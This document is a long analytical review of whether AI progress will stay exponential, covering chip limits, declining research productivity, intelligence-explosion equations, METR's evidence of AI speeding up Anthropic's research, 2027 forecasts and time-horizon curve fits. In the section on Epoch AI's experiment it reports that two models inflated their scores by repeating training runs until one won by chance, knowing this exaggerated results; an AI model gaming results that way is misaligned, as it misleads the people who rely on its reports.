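The last figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. Better methods depend partly on more computing power, because researchers use large amounts of it to test new methods.

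Longer training helps too. Extending a run from three months to a year gives four times as many operations, but few companies would want to wait much longer than that while competitors released newer models. Users can also let a finished model work longer on a hard problem, at a higher cost per answer.

Software around a model can greatly improve its results without changing the model. In 2024 Dettmers tested a small model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. It solved almost none, mainly because it miscopied the names of functions. When he added a program that matched each misspelt name to the nearest real one, the model solved 7%. Closing the formatting tags that it sometimes left open raised this to 14%, and further corrections raised it to 24%. GPT-4o, a much larger model, solved 25% with the surrounding software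 available at the time. Such corrections recover abilities that a model already has, so they work best where it fails for trivial reasons.

Energy efficiency still matters for cost. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and running it constantly for five years uses roughly $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If manufacturers make chips much cheaper, electricity will become the main expense, and the efficiency limit will determine how cheap computing can get. By Ho and colleagues' figures, a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would use about $4 billion of electricity on H100s at full speed, but $19 million on chips at the estimated efficiency limit.

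### Dettmers's case against general AI

Dettmers's December 2025 essay "Why AGI Will Not Happen" makes the boldest argument from hardware limits, beginning with the difficulty of moving data. Smaller transistors reduce the time and energy needed for arithmetic, but a chip must also fetch the numbers it works on, and this takes more of both the further they have to travel. He points out that a processor's caches, which are small stores of data, all use the same technology, yet the larger ones are slower only because of their size and their distance from the part that computes. Memory now fills most of a chip's area. He argues that engineers could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 operations a second, thousands of times as many as the H100, but could not supply it with data fast enough.

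He then claims that graphics chips reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as faster memory and less precise numbers. Chips have already gone from 16-bit to 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, and he sees little to gain from going further. He expects improvements in how chips work together in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

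The third part of the argument is that each equal step in AI performance requires multiplying the computing power used, which is becoming harder to pay for. While chips were improving exponentially, companies could pay for these steps with modest increases in spending, but now spending must grow exponentially. Dettmers concluded that AI had "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". He thinks an AI that tried to improve itself would face the same rising costs, so it could not set off an intelligence explosion.

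A week later, Dan Fu, a computer scientist who leads work on chip software at Together AI, published a reply, which the company's *Research POV* (2025) summarises. Fu argues that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity, because leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed and models answering users often use less than 10%. He adds that the models of 2025 were trained on older chips, so the effect of the newest and largest clusters had not yet appeared.

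Perfect use of the hardware would make training at most five times faster. At fourfold growth a year, that equals about 14 months of progress, so Fu's first point delays Dettmers's limit but doesn't remove it. His second point, about timing, doesn't remove it either. But Dettmers expects the limit so soon that even short delays matter.

Evidence from 2026 is mostly against Dettmers on hardware. Epoch AI reports that AI chips have continued to improve in both price and energy efficiency. It also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Moving data, which Dettmers considers the main obstacle, therefore improved faster than arithmetic. His essay did allow for a last round of gains from connecting chips better, so the next two years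 will be a stronger test. Liu's report that transistors are no longer getting cheaper supports Dettmers's worry about cost.

Even if Dettmers is right about chips, that doesn't show general AI is impossible. He would also need to show that it requires more computing power than companies will be able to assemble, and he doesn't estimate how much it requires. He argues that human brains have reached a physical limit because a pregnant woman could not feed herself and a child with a larger brain, and that digital computers are close to a similar limit. But a data centre's power supply isn't limited by how much one person can eat, and a 1-gigawatt site uses as much power as 50 million human brains.

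The disagreement is partly about what counts as general AI. Dettmers requires it to do physical work, and he expects robots to progress slowly because data about the physical world is expensive to collect. He is much more positive about software. When he debated Fu in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both said AI agents were already useful, and Dettmers advised listeners to use them or be left behind.

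## Whether rising research costs slow progress, and whether AI can offset them

Progress can slow long before transistors reach the size of atoms. Researchers usually find the easier improvements first, so each improvement tends to take more work than the last. If the number of researchers stays the same, the field advances more and more slowly. It can maintain its pace only by adding researchers.

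### Eighteen times the research effort

Economists have measured how much the effort has grown. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, treat the growth rate of a technology, or of a whole economy, as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is the percentage growth per researcher. Because research also needs equipment, the effective number of researchers is total research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker.

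Moore's law is their best-known example. The research effort needed to keep it going doubled about once a decade, and was about 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by nearly 7% a year.

Research productivity has also fallen in farming and medicine. Between 1969 and 2009, growth in US crop yields held steady or slowed, while research effort to raise yields grew by a factor of between 3 and more than 25, depending on the crop and on which research is included. New drug approvals per unit of research effort fell by a factor of about five between 1970 and 2014. For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues found that the years of life saved per publication and per clinical trial also fell overall.

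Across the US economy, the effective number of researchers has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Growth is therefore a little over half as fast as it was. To keep growth constant, the United States would have to double its research effort every 13 years.

These figures measure how much research it takes to make progress. As Nintil points out, they do not show whether progress has slowed, and in the case of Moore's law it had not. They also depend on measuring progress in percentages, a choice that Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions. Transistor counts rose about two-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each unit of research in 2014 added roughly 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip as in 1971. But an exponential forecast assumes steady percentage growth, so percentages are the right measure for testing it.

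### Gordon's great inventions

The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed life in ways that could happen only once. Electric light, running water, the car, the telephone and antibiotics all spread in that century. A household that gets running water stops carrying buckets, and no later invention can free it from that work again. Passenger travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet by 1958, and airliners have hardly become faster since.

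Gordon's *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) gives average growth rates for U.S. output per hour worked. Economists usually date the slowdown in this growth to 1973.

| Period | Growth per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1891–1972 | 2.33% | 30 |
| 1972–1996 | 1.38% | 51 |
| 1996–2004 | 2.46% | 29 |
| 2004–2012 | 1.33% | 52 |

If productivity had kept growing at its pre-1972 rate, Americans would have produced about a third more per hour in 2012 than they did. Gordon attributes the recovery after 1996 to computers and the internet, and stresses that it lasted eight years, compared with eighty for the earlier boom.

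Gordon's figures are good evidence that growth slowed, but they cannot show that it will stay slow. Each invention happens only once, but growth continued before 1970 because others followed. Gordon's forecast also assumes that nothing as important is coming. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the Progress Forum, contrasts him with the economist Tyler Cowen, who also thinks America has used up its easy gains but expects the stagnation to be temporary. The essay itself argues that stagnation does not follow from ideas becoming harder to find.

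For decades, research effort grew as problems got harder. Chipmakers added enough researchers to keep Moore's law steady, but the wider economy did not add enough to maintain its earlier growth rate. The number of researchers cannot keep doubling every 13 years, because the population grows far more slowly. AI systems could supply much more research effort, since a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers allow.

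### The equation behind an intelligence explosion

Whether AI could make up for harder problems depends on how strongly each improvement helps to produce the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of an AI system's ability, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how much the speed rises when ability rises. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and A grows exponentially. If r is between 0 and 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, and growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed. Growth is then hyperbolic, and in the formula A reaches infinity at a finite date.

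Take a system that starts at A = 1, with k = 0.1 and r = 1.5. Dividing both sides of the equation by A^1.5 and integrating gives

2 − 2/√A = 0.1t

and therefore

A = 1/(1 − 0.05t)²

After 20 years the bracket is zero and A is infinite. The first doubling takes 5.9 years and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. With the same starting point and the same k, other values of r give very different results:

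| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 19.9 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |
| 40 | 9 | 55 | No value |

For the first ten years the three columns stay fairly close, so early data would hardly distinguish them.

A model by the economist Charles Jones, which Ord discusses, connects r with the findings on research productivity:

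dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays constant, r equals 1 − β, which is less than 1.

Moore's law gives a rough value for β. Research productivity fell by nearly 7% for each 35% of growth in the transistor count, which makes β about 0.2 and r about 0.8. The model implies that if chipmakers had frozen their research effort, transistor counts would have risen about 77-fold over the next 20 years, compared with about 1,000-fold at the usual pace, and about 760-fold over 40 years, compared with a million-fold. Progress would have continued indefinitely, but well below the exponential trend.

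AI changes the equation because the researchers can themselves be copies of the technology they are improving. Suppose A is the efficiency with which AI uses computing power, and C is the computing power available for research. The amount of AI labour is then L = C × A, and Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Now r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, meaning that the benefit of more researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems. For example, if λ is 0.5, growth speeds up when β is 0.2 (r = 1.3) but slows down when β is 0.8 (r = 0.7). We can't tell from the figure for Moore's law which case is closer for AI, because β differs greatly between fields. Ord also notes that this model describes an explosion in efficiency. It provides ever more AI labour, but doesn't cover how intelligent that labour becomes.

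### Why growth must leave the formula

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. Ability may have a ceiling. A hyperbola can still fit the early part of a curve that later levels off, just as an exponential can fit the early part of an S-curve. Computing power, energy and money are also finite.

A second reason is that each round of improvement takes time. Engineers must design, train and test a new AI system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any given period. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total improvement in that period is finite, however much each round adds.

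The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the extreme case in 1985. Suppose AI does all the research needed to double computing speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, after which the speed is infinite. But if no doubling could take less than a week, the doublings would stop getting faster shortly before the four years were over. Computing speed would then double every week but remain finite.

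Ord proves that infinite growth by a finite date requires generation times that add up to a finite total and ability that rises without bound. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on add up to two years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on also keep getting shorter, but their sum has no limit, so they rule out infinite growth by any finite date.

Growth can keep accelerating faster than an exponential and still always have a finite value. The equation dA/dt = A log A produces double exponential growth, which Kurzweil sees in the history of computing. He preferred this equation because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Once Ord includes the generation time, this kind of growth becomes the default for a strong feedback loop. Ord's argument therefore makes a literal singularity unlikely but does not rule out very fast progress.

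### How much faster AI companies are improving their models

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, AI agents now write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

AI can do much of a company's programming without speeding up the company's progress by a comparable amount. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, yet the company had found no significant speed-up. DeepMind's internal index of AI ability had risen steadily, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

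A few weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). He may have been referring to models that Google released after the October report. For the earlier models, the report is better evidence than his statement because it gives measurements.

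The most detailed evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

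METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the central figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

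In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025 because a training method OpenAI already used had reached Anthropic. OpenAI's models sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when the company began training them to reason at length, and AI agents were too weak at the time to explain it. METR agrees that other factors probably played a larger role than AI in late 2025, but thinks AI is now the main cause.

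### What a doubling of progress would require

If METR is right, individual researchers have sped up by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through more computing power and through better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. If the two once contributed equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must arrive three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, uses a range of two to three.

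Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally, so that the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour:

speed-up in discovery = √(speed-up in labour)

A twofold speed-up in discovery then requires four times as much labour, and a threefold one requires nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates about tenfold for the present, and Anthropic staff informally report twelvefold.

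The agreement is suggestive, but the result depends heavily on the starting figure. METR says it would not be surprised by a speed-up of only 1.3 times. If computing power and methods contribute equally, the same reasoning would then require only about 2.6 times as much labour at the outset. Other evidence suggests a substantial effect on individuals. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this makes each researcher more than twice as productive.

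### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the pretraining loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. This was unexpected because each further reduction normally takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

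The ratio is high partly because the earlier decline was slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training. From 2022 to late 2026, the loss fell by an average of just under 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate.

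This fits the explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and then released a model that its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people did most of the work, and OpenAI then applied computing power that it had been unable to use before. The timing would reflect delayed results, not AI doing the research. Ord worries that the shape of the curve may instead be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text for the test.

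Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that the measure excludes reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two broader indices of ability show no matching break in OpenAI's trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggest that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer answers, but they call this a hypothesis. OpenAI's data show that pretraining is improving much faster than before, but not that AI is the cause.

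### A test of whether AI can invent a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested AI research ability more directly, by asking models to match a discovery people had made. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper on this method, each had to develop a new training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

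Neither model came close to the human method's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for this and excluded improper gains, the figure fell to 15%, and the remaining gain came from copying existing techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they acknowledged in their reasoning that this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People therefore had to check everything, which reduces the labour that AI saves.

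Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised the published method but still failed to match it, so carrying out an idea was an obstacle as well as thinking of one. But the experiment tested only one discovery and gave the models no human help. AI can speed up a research team considerably without being able to replace it, so Epoch AI's result and METR's estimate could both be right. Owen and Bye also report that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

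### Naam's sceptical case

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but doubts that this will cause an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

A loop sustains itself if a 1% improvement in AI leads to another improvement of at least 1% without more people or computers. If the loop is five times too weak, the first 1% leads to another 0.2%, then 0.04%, and so on, for a total of 1.25%. If it is ten times too weak, the total is 1.11%. In both cases, AI adds something to each advance, but progress still depends on other resources.

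Naam's main reason is that ideas get harder to find in AI, as they do elsewhere. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. Naam also argues that real research is harder than the tests forecasters rely on. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) develops this criticism further.

Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. OpenAI's loss figures and METR's assessment of Anthropic, which both came later, weaken that point, although a single doubling of speed is not a runaway process. Naam's argument about diminishing returns holds up better. Cotra accepts that returns diminish and disagrees mainly about whether AI labour is now growing fast enough to overcome this. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could prove the estimate wrong.

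### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew the opposite conclusion from the evidence on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4%.

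They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it, even if it could have the best people in the world. They reached this date by several methods:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent trend in AI's judgement about what to research | July to September 2027 |
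| Continue the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the research speed-up that each point on the capabilities index brings | July to December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's figure | February 2027 |

Most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from AI, so their dates could be too late. The full model includes it and gives the earliest date. When Lifland and colleagues also required the model's runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

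Keeping only the runs that match METR's figure is risky, because when a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, the observation or the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues explore several reasons why their model failed but reach no firm conclusion. The forecasts also cluster around 2027 partly because most of them use the same few measurements, many from Anthropic. If Anthropic's models sped up mainly because a new training method arrived late, several of the forecasts would be too early for the same reason.

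## Whether AI progress is exponential or levelling off

The AI Futures Project's dates for 2027 depend on recent trends continuing for another year or so. METR's record of time horizons is the best data for checking such forecasts because it runs from 2019 to late 2026, is public, and has been fitted with curves by both enthusiasts and sceptics that we can now compare with later models' results.

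### How METR measures time horizons

Most AI tests give a percentage score, which has to level off as it nears 100% even if AI keeps improving, so it cannot show whether progress is exponential. METR's time horizon, introduced in March 2025, avoids this problem because tasks can always get longer.

METR uses self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to complete the tasks as fast as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

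Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the length of the task. The fit determines h and β. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

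Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6, so its 80% horizon is only a little over an hour.

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

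### Doubling times and their errors

The original data gave a doubling time of about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated only models from 2023 onwards, so the first row below combines new estimates with old ones. Uncertainty ranges are in brackets.

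| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Changing the tasks made recent progress look faster, even though the two sets contain mostly the same models. The estimate for GPT-4 fell by 35%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

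| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The ranges widen as models approach the longest tasks METR has. METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and researchers estimated the rest. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter (the table's last row includes the correction) and tested how much other methodological choices affect the results. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Surprisingly, its horizon would also have fallen, to 9 hours,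 if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, because its occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and push the 50% point further out.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons, because an error that doubles every horizon leaves it unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

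Equal increases in time horizon may also not reflect equal increases in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so the choice of tasks may explain some of their rapid growth in those years, but it cannot explain the growth since then.

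METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year, and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human completion times in the new task collection are estimates, but the record shows no levelling off so far. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to improve faster in 2026.

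### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

Nine months earlier, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had concluded that the same kind of data might already be levelling off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's original estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

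h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here d is the model's release date and γ is the ceiling. The best fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, the average squared difference between each curve and METR's estimates. Three of them split ability into a base part and a reasoning part.

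| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 511.80 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.67 |

With horizons in minutes, the first figure means a typical error of about 5 minutes, and the figure for METR's exponential means about 18.

The comparison gives the S-curve an advantage, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They chose their S-curve to minimise the sum of squared errors in minutes, which depends almost entirely on the newest models. A 10% error on a horizon of 170 minutes adds 289 to the total, while a 100% error on a horizon of 5 minutes adds only 25. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where a given percentage error counts equally for every model. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and there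 were too few models to set some aside for testing.

A typical error of 5 minutes is also far smaller than the uncertainty in the data. METR's January revision raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. A curve that passes this close to the points has partly fitted their errors.

Even a better fit would provide little evidence about the ceiling. METR warns that small changes in early data can produce very different estimates of it. The last few points determine where the curve appears to bend, and they have the widest error ranges.

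### Base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect a slowdown. Until about 2023, they argue, AI improved because developers used more data and larger models. This source of progress then became too expensive, but in September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its models trained to reason at length. Reasoning kept the overall trend going. They write the horizon as a product:

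h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. When both parts follow S-curves, the fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

To show how such a product behaves, they prove a theorem about k technologies that start to level off one after another, at intervals of α. Between the first and last inflection points, total ability at time x is roughly

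exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

The percentage growth rate is then k − x/α. It starts at k, falls by one as each technology levels off, and reaches zero after the last. Growth can therefore look nearly exponential while several technologies are still improving, then flatten once all of them have levelled off.

The flattening follows from the assumption that there are only two technologies. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that progress will plateau in their model unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Kurzweil could accept both S-curves and expect a third. The data cannot show whether a third will come, because they contain no information about technologies not yet invented.

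Small gains in accuracy could also produce exponential growth in horizons. Ge and colleagues cite research showing that these gains add up over long tasks. If one mistake ruins a task, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing 693. The horizon grows exponentially as long as the error rate keeps falling by a constant percentage.

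### How later models compared

The single S-curve failed almost immediately. Its midpoint was in mid-2025, when the leading models in Ge and colleagues' data had horizons of about 100 minutes. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so the ceiling would be around 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. Within weeks of the paper's appearance, METR measured Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and even the bottom of the error range, 5.3 hours, is well above that ceiling. Astral Codex Ten puts the paper first in its list of slowdowns that forecasters expected too soon.

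The model with separate base and reasoning parts stayed close to METR's seven-month doubling trend slightly longer, until about July 2026, and then flattened. By a rough calculation, its time horizon would be about 6 hours at the second inflection point, with a ceiling of about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 reached that ceiling in February, and METR's November figure of a working week is more than three times as high.

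METR's original exponential was also too low. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have grown from three hours in November 2025 to about 10 hours a year later. The later data therefore refute both Wharton curves, but they don't confirm the METR trend that those curves were meant to challenge.

Ge and colleagues said they were not making a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show that the data then available could not rule out a plateau, and they were right. But they mistakenly treated an inflection point estimated from 15 noisy measurements as evidence that an inflection had occurred.

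### A forecast based on counting AI systems

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, had used S-curves to forecast AI a year earlier. They described the history of AI as a sum of S-curves, one for each wave of research:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave i has a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ and a number wᵢ that sets how long the wave takes. The curve can level off and then rise again, as AI research did after its two earlier booms ended in disappointment. The paper concluded that the present wave was developing fastest in about 2024 and would decline around 2035–2040 unless researchers made a fundamental innovation. A singularity therefore seemed unlikely in the foreseeable future.

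L is the number of well-known AI systems that developers had produced by each year from 1950 to 2023. Jin and colleagues checked the result against the number of AI papers, but neither count measures what AI can do. If a few companies put their resources into fewer, more capable systems, the count could level off while ability rose faster. Something like this may have happened, since METR's time horizon rose about 200-fold between GPT-4 in 2023 and Opus 4.6 in 2026. It has also doubled faster since 2024, the year the wave was predicted to grow fastest, than it did before.

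The data also end just before the estimated midpoint, so they contain no sign of the slowdown itself. Testing the forecast is harder still because it allows for a fundamental innovation without defining one. Models trained to reason at length appeared in 2024, after the data ended. Anyone who considers them a fundamental innovation can say that the forecast no longer applies, while others can wait until 2040 to judge it.

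### Benchmark tasks and real work

Exponential growth on METR's tasks matters less if AI is much worse at ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that it is. OpenAI and Google have released data on how well their models do the work that employees give them. Naam converted the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the time horizons that METR's tests would suggest.

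| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon on real work | About 16 minutes | About 9 minutes |
| Horizon suggested by benchmarks | 33 times longer | 41 times longer |
| Horizon in the original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times longer | 114 times longer |

The times in the first row come from Faisal's report, which describes OpenAI's as adjusted. *AI 2027* is a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. For Google, the benchmarks suggest a horizon of about six hours, compared with nine minutes at work.

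Factors of 33 and 41 are each about five doublings, which would take about a year and a half at METR's latest pace. If horizons grew as fast on real work as on benchmarks, Naam's gap would delay the forecast progress by only that long. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. A widening gap would be a more serious problem for the forecasts, although four months is a short period from which to infer one.

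One of three objections Naam lists from critics is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be a poor basis for the conversion. Naam's benchmark horizons are estimates from a formula, not METR measurements of those models. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

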